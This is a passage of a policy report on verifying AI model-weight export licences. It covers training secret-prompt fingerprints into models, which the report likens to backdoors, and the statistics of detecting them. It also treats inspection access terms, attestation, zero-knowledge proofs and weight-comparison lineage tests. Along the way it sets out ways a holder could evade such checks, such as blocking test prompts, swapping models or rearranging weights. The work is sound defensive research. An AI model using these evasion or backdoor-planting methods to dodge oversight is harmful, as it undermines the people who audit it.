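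The exporter should also save the order in which the training data was used, since some query tests check for traces of that order. A list of the model's published relatives is also useful, because if the exporter has released an earlier version, a suspect model may legally descend from it.

Because BIS's case files have gaps, the exporter and the authority should each keep their own copy of these records. Keeping them for five years may also not be long enough, because the weights will still work after that.

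### How developers train in a mark

If every holder receives the same file, these records cannot show which holder leaked it. The exporter can make the copies distinguishable by training a different mark into each one, usually a set of secret prompts that only that copy answers in a particular way.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* describes marking a model by training it to answer ten prompts with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Each prompt contained a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names or random word fragments, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The researchers mixed in about 50 ordinary instructions so that the model would still behave normally. Marking a model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute on one chip. The paper reports that fine-tuning erased none of the marks across 11 models.

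Ordinary users do not send nonsense prompts, so a company that runs the model can filter them out. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, used natural English prompts instead. Making the model give a random answer to a natural prompt requires a large change that damages its other abilities, so they also changed how they chose the answers.

The method starts from the model's probabilities for the next word. After "The best thing to plant in spring is", for example, a model might put 80% of its probability on tomatoes, peas and lettuce. The method skips these words and picks one of the three next most likely words at random, perhaps radishes, so the secret answer is sensible but uncommon. On average, the unmarked model gave such answers a probability of 1.4%.

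The researchers then trained the model to give the secret answers, and took two steps to protect its other abilities. After each training update, they moved the weights three-quarters of the way back to their original values. They also used ordinary text that the model had written for a quarter of the training data. Earlier methods had used about 100 secret prompts. This one put 24,576 into Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, without a significant drop on standard benchmarks.

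Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that marking a model is closely related to planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. A foreign holder could reasonably object to receiving a marked copy. The licence should at least disclose that the copy is marked, and an independent laboratory could check that marking has not changed the model in other ways.

### How well marks survive

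To measure survival, Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models on Alpaca, a public set of sample instructions and answers. They then checked whether the secret answer was still the most likely one. With 1,024 secret prompts in the eight-billion-weight model, the results depended heavily on how they had made the mark:

| Secret answers | Restraints during marking | Benchmark score before fine-tuning | Secret prompts that still worked after fine-tuning |
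| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random words | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random words | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Sensible but uncommon words | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Sensible but uncommon words | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The researchers chose the last combination because it kept the highest benchmark score. An export authority might prefer the one above it, which loses 3.1 points but preserves nearly all of the secret prompts. The exporter has a product to sell and may disagree, so the licence should specify the survival rate that a mark must reach in tests before shipment.

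Of 8,192 secret prompts, more than 60% (over 4,900) survived. Adding more prompts lowers the survival rate but increases the number that survive.

These figures are for fairly light fine-tuning of a small model. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, but a holder adapting a frontier model to a new field might train it on billions of words. The 0% erasure in the 2024 paper also comes from ordinary fine-tuning, by users who were not trying to remove the mark. Neither result shows whether the mark would survive a determined attempt to remove it.

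A mark's survival after fine-tuning also doesn't reliably predict its survival after merging or compression. If a holder averages a marked copy equally with an unmarked version of the same model, the merged model keeps only half of the change that marking made to each weight, and some secret answers may become less likely than the ordinary ones. Compression changes every weight slightly, which could have the same effect where the secret answer was only slightly more likely. Nasery and colleagues found that a model assigns lower probability to its secret answers as their number grows, so a heavily marked copy may also be more likely to lose some of them through merging or compression.

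The exporter can measure this directly. Before shipment, it could compress the marked copy to the usual sizes, merge it with an unmarked version in several proportions, and fine-tune it on different kinds of data. It would then count the secret prompts that still worked and give the results to the authority. These tests would cost little compared with training the model, except perhaps for the heaviest fine-tuning.

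### The chance of a false match

An unrelated model will sometimes give a secret answer by luck. Suppose the exporter has put 32 secret prompts in a copy, an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each, and the tester declares a match at five hits or more. On average, an unrelated model will score 0.32 hits. If the matches are independent, the probability of exactly five is the number of ways to choose five prompts from 32, multiplied by the chance of five hits and 27 misses:

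201,376 × 0.01^5 × 0.99^27 ≈ 1.54 × 10^-5

Adding the probabilities of six or more hits brings the total to about 1.6 in 100,000. If 77% of the secret prompts survive, a true derivative will score about 25 hits and almost never fewer than five. If only 20% survive, the test will miss it about one time in five.

The false-match rate depends heavily on the assumed 1%. At 1.4%, the average that Nasery and colleagues measured in the unmarked model, it rises to about 8 in 100,000, and at 3% to about 250 in 100,000. The exporter should therefore try the secret prompts on many unrelated models before shipment, including its own other models.

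Independence between prompts matters just as much. The ten prompts in the 2024 paper all had the same answer, and an unrelated model that gave that answer to one piece of gibberish by chance might give it to all of them. In the extreme case, all 32 prompts match or none do, and the chance of a false match is the full 1%. Using a different answer for each prompt reduces this risk.

Nasery and colleagues also derive a guarantee that does not rely on the 1%. They pick each secret answer at random from three candidates. As long as the choices stay secret, no unrelated model can have more than a one-in-three chance of matching. If the tester uses M prompts, picks each answer from k candidates and declares a match at more than m hits, then

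false-match rate ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

where m must be larger than M/k. This guarantee is much more demanding. With 32 prompts and three candidates, a rate of 1.6 in 100,000 requires more than 24 hits. A derivative that keeps 77% of its secret prompts would fall short almost half the time. With 1,024 prompts the tester needs more than 417 hits, and the same derivative would score about 788. Large marks are therefore worth having where the authority expects a holder to challenge the result in court.

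The authority must also allow for the number of comparisons it makes. If it tests 1,000 suspect models against the marks of 20 holders, it makes 20,000 comparisons. If each comparison has a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is about 27%.

### Tracing a leak to one holder

Natural similarity between models can show descent from the licensed weights, but a leaked model will resemble every holder's unmarked copy equally. If each copy has its own mark, the tester can try each holder's secret prompts and see which set works. A match also helps rule out descent from a published relative, which would not contain the mark.

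The match identifies a copy but doesn't show who is responsible, since a thief may have taken the file from the holder, or an employee of the exporter may have leaked it before delivery. The exporter could also make a false claim by searching a rival's model for unusual answers and presenting them as a mark. To prevent this, the exporter should give the authority a hash of the full list of secret prompts and answers before shipment. The authority can later use the hash to check that the list has not changed, and the hash does not reveal the list.

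Each use of a secret prompt risks exposing it, because whoever runs the suspect model may record it and block it in future. Nasery and colleagues advise treating a prompt as public once a tester has used it. A copy with 24,576 secret prompts would allow 768 tests of 32 prompts each, if fine-tuning erased none of them, whereas a single visit could use up all the prompts in a copy with only ten.

Holders might also pool their copies. If each copy has its own secret prompts, the copies will disagree on exactly those prompts, and the group can avoid being identified. Nasery and colleagues therefore assign each secret prompt to a random selection of the copies, so that any small group will have some in common. They simulated 2,048 marked copies, three of whose holders worked together. Each copy had a 24.3% chance of receiving any given prompt. With more than 2,048 prompts in all, or about 500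 per copy, the tester almost always identified at least one of the three, because about 1.4% of the prompts, or 29 of 2,048, would be in all three copies.

In the researchers' formula, the number of prompts needed to guarantee this result grows in proportion to 2^K × K^(K+1), where K is the number of holders who cooperate. Going from three holders to four multiplies it by about 25. The researchers expect large groups to be rare, because running K models for every question costs K times as much. That assumption is fair for commercial companies, but less so for several holders in one country whose government wants to hide a diversion and is willing to pay.

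## The test access a licence would have to grant

The exporter's records and marks are useless until someone can query the suspect model or read its weights. A foreign holder has no general duty to allow either, and US export control officers cannot conduct investigations abroad. An inspector can do only what the holder has agreed to and its government tolerates. A licence for model weights would therefore have to specify that access before shipment, while the holder still needs something from the exporting country.

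### Levels of access

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities sort access into "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box", but they don't agree on what the terms mean. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities behind its answers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses the term for access to logs, operators' instructions and records of what the system did, but not to the model's internals. A licence that granted "grey-box access" could mean either, so it would be safer to list what the inspector may do.

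| Access | What an inspector can establish | What the holder gives up | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public answers | Whether a public product responds to secret prompts or resembles the reference copy | Almost nothing | Private models, and which model gave an answer |
| Private queries with output probabilities | The same for unreleased models, with fewer questions | Knowledge of unreleased models, and material that helps others imitate them | Whether filters or hidden instructions changed the answers |
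| Queries with filters and system prompts removed | How the model itself responds | Its product instructions, and a view of the model without safeguards | Whether the holder connected the right model |
| Weights read in place by the authority's software | Whether a file matches the inventory, and how close its weights are to the reference copy | The results of its own training, if the software leaks | Copies elsewhere, and distilled models |
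| Logs of copying, training and serving | How the holder made a model, where files went and who used them | Customer names, research plans and perhaps personal data | Anything the holder did not log |

The authority needs no licence condition to query a public product, and it can do so without warning. It can also test companies that never signed a licence. But this access depends on the operator's goodwill, because the operator can close the tester's account.

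*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work that found black-box methods unreliable for detecting backdoors. An inspector looking for a mark has an advantage over most evaluators because the exporter has supplied the secret prompts. A match through a public product can therefore be good evidence, but a failure to match is weak evidence because the operator may have changed or blocked the answers.

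Output probabilities let the inspector learn more from each question. Suppose a retrained model still gives a secret answer a probability of 15%, compared with 1.4% in an unmarked model. If an ordinary answer is now more likely, an inspector who sees only the top answer will record a miss, but one who sees the probabilities will notice the tenfold difference. Asking the question 20 times, with each answer sampled from the model's output probabilities, would produce the secret answer at least once in 96% of cases, but the same test on an unmarked model would also produce it in about 25%.

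Inspectors need to query the model without a system prompt or filter. A system prompt is a set of instructions that an operator places before every user's question. It might tell the model to refuse text that looks meaningless, which would keep inspectors from detecting a mark made of nonsense words. A filter is a separate program that blocks or rewrites questions and answers. Removing them also removes protections against dangerous requests, so the holder should be able to watch the session.

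A licence holder who gives the inspector a private line to the model could connect it to an unrelated model instead. One safeguard is to send the same ordinary questions to the private line and the public service and see whether they behave like the same model. A stronger safeguard is to read the weights on the server and compute their hash.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a suitable arrangement called "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any process on a model without copying its parameters. For a lineage test, the authority would supply a program and the holder would read its code. The program would then run on the holder's machine and send out only the scores.

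Holders will worry that the weights could leak through the inspector's connection. The security terms of the January 2025 US rule set a useful threshold for judging this risk. They required any interface that could release all of a model's weights within six months to be narrow and well defined. For a four-terabyte model, that threshold is about 250 kilobytes a second. A test of 1,024 prompts that returned the 20 most likely next words for each, with their probabilities, would release well under one megabyte in total.

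An inspector can learn things from logs that testing the model cannot reveal, such as who received a copy. Because the holder writes the logs, the inspector should check them against other evidence, such as how much the holder's chips were used. If 10,000 chips each sustain 10^15 operations a second, retraining that takes 5 × 10^25 operations would last about 58 days. An unexplained two-month gap in the training log would be long enough for this retraining, and so worth asking about.

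At a minimum, the licence should grant private, unfiltered queries that return output probabilities for every model on the declared inventory. It should also let the authority read the weights and logs of any model it selects. Reading everything on every visit would probably not be worthwhile, but the holder should not be able to choose what the inspector reads.

### What chip and data-centre rules allow

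The closest established precedent is the validated end-user programme, which dates from 2007 and removes the need for a separate licence for each shipment to approved companies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires a statement signed by someone who can legally bind the company. The company must agree to let US officials review its compliance with the authorisation on site. An older section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also required the company to open its records on request.

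BIS extended the programme to data centres in October 2024. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the applicant's government would have to give the United States assurances, and agencies would consider whether the applicant agreed to on-site checks. BIS would set any further conditions in the approval letter. Data-centre applicants also have to describe how they log activity and control access.

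These terms give officials a basis for visiting a site and reading records. They do not mention running a program on the company's computers, and a holder could reasonably argue that a "review" does not include doing so. A weights licence should name the tests to prevent that argument.

The 2025 rule contained the only detailed US security terms written for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a validated data centre to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. An accredited outside assessor had to certify the centre's security every year, and the centre had to cooperate with BIS audits of its records and facilities. A centre that breached the terms could lose its status or chip allocations, or be refused future licences.

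BIS never enforced the rule, though a copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still contained the terms in August 2026. The control on weights that the terms supported no longer exists. The terms are still useful for drafting, but they dealt with theft and record-keeping, so an assessor could have certified every lock and password without checking whether one model descended from another.

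A chip rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January comes closer to independent testing. It allowed case-by-case review of licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 to go to China and Macau. Before export, a laboratory had to confirm that each shipment's performance matched the application, and it could test a representative sample of its own choosing. The laboratory had to:

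- have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there;
- be free of control from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo;
- have no stake in any party to the sale, and gain nothing from it except its fee;
- have the expertise to confirm the chips' technical specifications.

BIS could disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. But the exporter chose the laboratory, so laboratories had a reason to accommodate exporters.

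If the chips' recipient rented out computing power, the same rule required the applicant to verify that neither the recipient nor its customers would transfer weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS authorisation. BIS said it would routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any methods it deemed appropriate. That wording could cover a lineage test, but the rule did not give BIS a reference copy to compare with a suspect model. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq (2026), BIS would probably do more checking with at least $10 million in new funding to enforce end-use restrictions on advanced chips.

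The Gulf is a weaker precedent than its prominence suggests. Export licences are not normally public, and accounts of those for the United Arab Emirates focus on money. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reported that the UAE had to invest a dollar in US AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, and mentioned no inspection term in those licences. The same article described a draft worldwide rule under which buyers of mid-sized chip clusters might have to accept on-site inspections. Tom's Hardware later reported that the government had withdrawn the draft, and a US official said it had never gone beyond an early stage.

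In February 2026 G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, announced a voluntary assurance scheme for its US chips. A State Department official quoted in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) said the scheme would use cryptographic tracking and end-user checks to show US policymakers that nobody was misusing the clusters. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its controls on the UAE, and G42 no longer needed a licence for advanced chips.

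That approval expires on 10 April 2027 unless G42 has become a US company by then, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) adds that Commerce could renew the approval instead, and that export control experts did not know what becoming a US company would involve. An expiry date is a good idea for a weights licence because the holder then has to earn renewal, but the condition for renewal should be much clearer than this one.

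### Licence conditions and sample wording

No government is known to have adopted conditions like the following for model weights. The wording is a proposal, and its time limits are starting points for negotiation.

**A current inventory.** The authority cannot ask for access to a model it has never heard of.

> The holder shall list every copy of the licensed weights, every derivative and every other model it trains. The list shall give each model's hash, location, origin and use. The holder shall update it within five working days of any change.

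The 2025 rule required validated data centres to report chip inventories twice a year. Model inventories would have to be more frequent, because a holder can make a derivative in days. Whoever writes the inventory could also omit models, so the authority needs other ways to find them.

**Checkpoints and logs.** A dispute may arise long after the holder has replaced the model.

> For ten years, the holder shall keep the final weights of every listed model, at least 20 evenly spaced checkpoints from each training run, and its logs of copying, training and serving. It shall not delete any of these while a check is open.

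Twenty checkpoints of a four-terabyte model take up 80 terabytes, which fits on a few thousand dollars' worth of hard drives. The serving logs are more sensitive, but they could record the customer, the model and the amount of use without keeping the text of every conversation.

**Notice.** An inspector needs time to travel and the holder needs time to prepare, but the holder should not be able to use that time to replace a model.

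> On receiving notice of a check, the holder shall stop all deletions at once, send the authority the hashes of all listed models within 24 hours, and admit inspectors within five working days. The authority may test remotely without notice.

Sending hashes early commits the holder to particular files without revealing them. If a file on the server has a different hash a week later, the holder has to explain why.

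**Who may test.** The exporter knows its model best, but it may compete with the holder and should not see the holder's unreleased work.

> The authority's staff, or a laboratory that the authority selects and pays, shall carry out the tests. The laboratory shall have no financial interest in the exporter, the holder or their competitors. The exporter shall receive the rating but not the underlying data.

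The host government might reject a requirement, like the one in the chip rule, that the laboratory be American. The two governments could agree on a laboratory in another country, or each appoint experts to watch the same test.

The licence would have to grant access to models that the holder says it built itself. If the holder decides which models are derivatives, it can exempt a derivative from testing by claiming to have built it independently. This is likely to be the hardest condition to negotiate, because holders will say that their own models have nothing to do with the licence.

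> The holder shall give the same access to every model it trains with more than 10^24 operations, whether or not it considers the model a derivative. The authority shall use the results only to judge compliance with this licence.

The threshold exempts small experiments, but it can also exempt models derived from the licensed one. A distilled model can be small and still useful, and a light fine-tune adds few operations of its own. The licence should count the operations used to train the original model towards the total for any model that starts from its weights, and let the authority test models below the threshold when it has specific grounds.

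**Sub-licensees and cloud hosts.** The holder's consent does not bind anyone else.

> The holder shall not place the licensed weights or a derivative with another organisation, including a cloud host, until the authority has approved that organisation and the organisation has signed these access terms.

Under the data-centre programme's stricter rule for goods, the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed transfers within a country only between approved sites of the same company. The inspector can also use a cloud host's records of storage and network traffic as a second set of logs, which the holder did not write.

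**The host government's consent.** The laws of a holder's country may prevent it from admitting foreign officials or sending test results abroad, even if it is willing.

> This licence takes effect when the host government confirms in writing that the authority may carry out these checks on its territory and take the results out of the country.

The 2025 rule made some foreign data centres eligible only under an arrangement between the two governments, which either government could end. For weights, the consent should come before shipment and last as long as the holder has a copy.

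The authority should be able to act on a holder's refusal to allow tests without proving that the holder made a forbidden model.

> Failure to give access within 30 days is a breach of this licence, whether the holder or its government prevents the check. The holder's right to use the weights then ends. The exporter shall stop supplying updates and support, and the authority may suspend the holder's other licences.

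A thirty-day limit is half the period that BIS now allows before it starts to put a company on its Unverified List, and the shorter limit makes sense because files are easy to move. The penalties need to withhold things the holder still wants, such as chips or the next model, because the weights keep working after the holder loses the right to use them. A refusal is not evidence that a derivative exists, so the authority should record it as a breach of the access terms.

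### Why the prompts should be secret

A holder that knows the test prompts could train the model to answer them differently, block them with a filter or send them to an unrelated model. Training the hedgehog mark into a model took less than a minute, and training out the answers to a known list of prompts might not take much longer.

The inspector should draw the secret prompts at random from a much larger pool on the day of the test, and mix them with ordinary questions. If 32 secret prompts were placed among 3,200 and read like normal English, the holder's staff would have trouble picking them out.

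If the prompts are kept secret, the holder cannot check whether the tester chose them fairly. A tester could try thousands of questions, keep those on which two unrelated models happen to agree, and present them as the test. To rule this out, the authority should deposit a hash of the whole pool and the scoring rule with a third party before the visit. Each side could then contribute a random number, and the two numbers together would determine which prompts the inspector uses, so that neither side could steer the choice.

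Keeping the prompts secret does not help if the holder can recognise the inspector. If only inspectors use a particular connection, the holder will know when a test is under way and could connect another model for the day. This is another reason to send some prompts through ordinary customer accounts and to check the hash of the running model.

### Testing without revealing the weights

Who owns the suspect model determines what each side must keep secret. If the holder owns it, only the suspect model and the secret prompts are sensitive, because the holder already has the reference copy. If a company outside the licence owns it, neither side can show its weights to the other, because taking the reference copy to that company could itself be a diversion.

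#### A sealed test computer

Both sides could load their encrypted models into a computer with no network connection. The computer would run a program that both had inspected, display the scores and erase everything else. Nuclear arms control has a similar problem, since inspectors want to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on "information barriers", instruments that would measure a warhead and show only whether it passed.

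Each side might suspect the other of tampering with the computer. They could buy several identical ones and choose one at random for the test, leaving the others for each side to take apart.

The hardware needed, and its cost, depend on the type of test. A program that compares weights can read the two models layer by layer, without holding either one fully in memory. One ordinary server could read two four-terabyte files at five gigabytes a second in about 27 minutes. A test that questions a model of that size would need a computer that can hold the whole model in fast memory. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so this would take at least 29 chips, or four of the usual eight-chip servers, which would probably cost more than a million dollars. These are estimates, and no authority is known to have built such a computer for lineage tests.

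The program should also compute the hash of each model it receives. Otherwise the suspect's owner could load a harmless model instead, and the test would give a correct result for the wrong model.

#### Hardware attestation

Attestation, a technique that some processors support, could let the agreed test run on the holder's own servers. The processor computes a hash of the program it is running and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The authority checks the signature with the manufacturer and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. The processor also encrypts the data in memory or blocks outside access to it, so the machine's operator cannot read it.

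Nvidia has supported attestation on its AI chips since the H100. In a 2024 benchmark on models of up to 70 billion weights, the company Phala found that the protections slowed typical use by less than 7%. Slowdown and model size are therefore not the main obstacles.

The main obstacle is that the holder has the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from current Intel and AMD processors using a device costing less than $1,000 attached to the server's memory. Nvidia's protected systems also rely on these processors. Someone with the keys can forge an attestation that the agreed program ran. Attestation protects well against a remote hacker, but an authority that suspects the holder itself should not depend on it alone. Inspectors could bring the server with them, or watch it throughout the test.

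#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. The holder would first give the authority a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which, like a hash, would make any later change to them detectable. The holder would then prove that the committed model gives certain answers to certain prompts, or that its weights have a certain similarity to the reference copy. The authority would not have to trust the holder's computers.

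A proof takes far more computing than the calculation it verifies. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. In 2025, another system, zkGPT, took under 25 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. If zkLLM's time grew in proportion to model size, one run of a model with two trillion weights would take about 38 hours to prove, and a test of 32 prompts about 51 days. More chips would shorten these times, as would a model that uses only some of its weights for each word. It is uncertain whether any system has handled a model close to that size as of 2026.

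Proofs about weights look more promising than proofs about answers. Comparing two sets of weights number by number takes about as much arithmetic as producing two or three words of text, so the calculation to be proved is fairly small. A holder could still commit to one model and use another, so the authority would have to confirm that the running service uses the committed model, for instance by checking that both give the same answers to unannounced questions.

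For a first generation of licences, the sealed computer seems the best choice for disputed cases, because it needs no new cryptography and both sides can take one apart to inspect it. Attested tests on the holder's servers would be cheaper for routine checks, where the authority has no reason for suspicion.

### Deployments that keep the weights sealed

An exporter could avoid much of this by never giving the holder readable weights. In 2025 Google began offering its Gemini models on customers' own premises through Google Distributed Cloud, including at sites with no internet connection. The customer's data stays on site. The model is encrypted when it is sent to Nvidia's chips, and the hardware blocks outside access to the chips' own memory while the model runs, so the customer can use the model but cannot read its weights.

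A sealed deployment would reduce what inspectors have to test. A holder that cannot read the weights cannot compress, merge or fine-tune them on its own. Any fine-tuning would go through the exporter's software, which could log it. Inspectors would mainly check that the seals are intact, that the attestation reports match the approved software and that the number of machines is correct. Distillation would remain possible because the holder still sees the model's answers, so the authority would still need to run query tests on the holder's other models.

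Sealing also gives the authority a sanction that it lacks with an ordinary copy. The exporter could supply keys that each last 90 days, by courier if the site is offline, and withhold the next one if the holder refused a check. The model would then stop working, though the holder could still use anything already extracted from it.

Some holders will refuse these terms. A foreign government may want its own copy because it fears that the United States could switch the model off, and the episode of June 2026 will not have eased that fear. TEE.fail suggests that a holder with time, skilled engineers and physical possession of the machines might also break the seal. Sealed deployment therefore suits companies that want to use a model near their data better than states that want independence. An authority that agrees to give such a state readable weights should insist on the full set of access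 terms before export.

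## Comparing the weights themselves

If the licence lets inspectors read the holder's models in place, they can start by checking them against the hashes that the exporter recorded before shipment. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which a program can read and hash in about eight minutes at two gigabytes a second.

A matching hash identifies an exact copy, but changing even one weight in a trillion prevents a match. To recognise an altered copy, the inspector has to measure how close two sets of weights are and judge whether unrelated models could be that close by chance.

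### Why fine-tuned weights stay close to their parent

Developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before training it. Fine-tuning starts from another model's trained weights and usually changes each one only slightly. Two models trained from separate random starts have no such connection between their weights, even if they learned from the same text. Many different sets of weights can do the same job, and training doesn't push both models towards the same set.

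A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and near 0 for unrelated lists. Two random grids of 4,096 by 4,096 weights typically have a similarity of about 0.0002, positive or negative. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.998 between the model Mistral 7B and a compressed copy of it. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

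Random changes large enough to hide this resemblance would also ruin the model. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, added noise to the embeddings of Llama-3.2-3B (the lists of numbers that represent each token). When the noise was as large as the embeddings, the cosine similarity was still 0.707, but the model's score on a multiple-choice exam had fallen from 54.1% to 26.0%, about what guessing would achieve.

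Long retraining is harder to handle. It left the weights of the mathematics model Llemma further from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models, so the raw distance between two models' weights needs to be compared with a baseline.

### The permutation test

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, get this comparison by shuffling one of the two models. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to disprove, is that the two sets of weights are statistically independent. This holds if the models started from separate random numbers, even if both trained on the same data or one learned from the other's answers, so the test can miss distilled models.

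The test relies on a symmetry in neural networks. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and passes the result on through another set of weights. Swapping two units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the layer's output.

Before training, the units' weights are random, so every order of the units is equally likely. The usual training methods treat all units alike, so if the units had started in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. A shuffled copy is therefore as likely a result of training as the model itself.

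An independently trained suspect has no reason to be closer to the reference copy than to its shuffled versions. A fine-tuned suspect does, because it has inherited the order of the units. The test has four steps:

1. Measure the distance between the two models' weights in each layer, add up the distances and put a minus sign in front. This is the score, and a higher score means that the models are closer.
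2. Shuffle the reference copy's hidden units at random and calculate the score again. (Zhu and colleagues also shuffle the positions in the lists of numbers that pass between layers.)
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Count the shuffled versions that score at least as high as the original.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the original) / (1 + number of shuffles)

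If four of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the original, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005, because the original counts as one of the 1,000 arrangements. If none do, p is 1/1,000, or 0.001, which is the lowest possible value however close the two models are.

The algorithm printed in the paper instead subtracts the fraction of lower scores from one, which would give a p-value of zero when the original scores higher than every shuffle. The paper's lowest p-value with 99 shuffles is 0.01, which fits the formula above. *Testing Independence under Biased Sampling* (2019) gives the same formula for permutation tests in general.

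The guarantee against false matches depends only on how the exporter trained the reference copy, and it holds for any suspect model that is independent of that copy. This is useful to an export authority because a holder that tampers with its own model can cause a missed match but cannot invalidate the p-value and then complain of a false accusation.

### Smaller p-values

A p-value floor of 0.001 is too high for an authority that tests many models, because about one in every 1,000 unrelated models can be expected to reach it by luck. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023), which uses a permutation test to check whether a model saw exam questions in training, notes that very low p-values require a lot of computing. Reaching one in a million takes 999,999 shuffles, which would take one machine about 15 years if each comparison took eight minutes.

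Zhu and colleagues avoid the shuffling by using a different score. For each layer, they calculate the cosine similarity between every hidden unit in one model and every hidden unit in the other, then find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. In a derivative, unit 1 should match unit 1, unit 2 should match unit 2, and so on. In an unrelated model, the order of the matches is random. Even with only ten units, a random order has a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of putting them all in the right place.

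The matching does not have to be perfect. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far it agrees with the original order:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of hidden units, and d is the difference between a unit's position and that of its match. A perfect match gives r = 1, and a random order gives a value near 0. A standard formula gives the significance of r, so no shuffling is necessary. Llama 2's seven-billion-weight version has 11,008 hidden units per layer, enough to give even a weak correlation of 0.1 a p-value below 10^-25.

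The hidden units of each layer can be shuffled separately, so if two models are unrelated, their layers give independent p-values. Zhu and colleagues combine these by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. If each of 32 layers gave a weak p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 1.6 in 100 million.

### Results on 21 models

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models that share the design of Llama's seven-billion-weight version. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related and 141 unrelated, according to the developers' documentation. For the related pairs, the distance test gave a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 shuffles. The matching test gave values below 2.2 × 10^-308, the smallest number the software could store in its normal format. P-values for the unrelated pairs spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should.

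The related pairs included Llama 2 and Llemma, a derivative trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The tests therefore detected a relationship that raw distance misses. The matching test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

A good test should not indicate that one model descends from another just because the two were trained similarly. To check this, the researchers trained two seven-billion-weight models on the same dataset with the same method, but with different random starting weights and the data in a different order. They ran four tests at each of four stages of training, up to 18 billion tokens. The lowest p-value was 0.027, which is unremarkable among 16 results.

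These are strong results, though 21 models are a small sample. Many of the 69 related pairs also share a model, so together they provide less evidence than 69 separate cases would.

### Weights that have been rearranged

The order of hidden units does not affect a model's answers, so a holder could change it after fine-tuning. The tests described so far would then miss the derivative. Zhu and colleagues designed another version for this case.

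In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, the gate and up projections, and multiplies their results. The researchers conjecture that any reordering of the units that preserves the model's answers must generally move both sets together. Their robust test feeds the same text to both models and matches the hidden units twice, once by their gate values and once by their up values. The two matchings will agree if the models are related, even when someone has reordered the units, but there is no reason to expect agreement if the models are unrelated.

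This version has no mathematical guarantee, so its output is not strictly a p-value. But on the 141 unrelated pairs, the values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be. For every related pair, the value was below 2.2 × 10^-308.

The researchers then replaced the hidden-unit layers of Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, one at a time with wider layers trained from scratch to imitate the originals. The test still linked every replaced layer to Llama 2. The weakest result was about 10^-26, for a layer whose replacement was a poor imitation, and all the others were below 10^-173. The researchers left the rest of the model unchanged each time, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a holder replaced everything.

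The robust test also works when the two models have different sizes. Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of the larger model with every layer of the smaller one and matched all 28 layers of the smaller model to layers in the larger one. With their cut-off of 1 in 10,000, fewer than 0.1 false matches would be expected across the 896 comparisons, if the test's values behave like p-values. For the more heavily pruned Llama-3.2-1B, they matched 13 of 16 layers.

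### Other methods and their error rates

Several other groups compare weights or activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. HuRef multiplies certain weight matrices together so that common rearrangements cancel out, then takes the cosine similarity of the two models' products. PDF measures how widely the weights are spread in each layer's attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different words. It then checks whether the spread changes from layer to layer in the same way in both models.

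*REEF* (2024) uses activations instead. The tester gives both models the same 200 questions and, for each model, makes a table of how similar its activations are for each pair of questions. REEF then compares the two tables using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Because both tables have 200 rows and 200 columns, the models can have different sizes.

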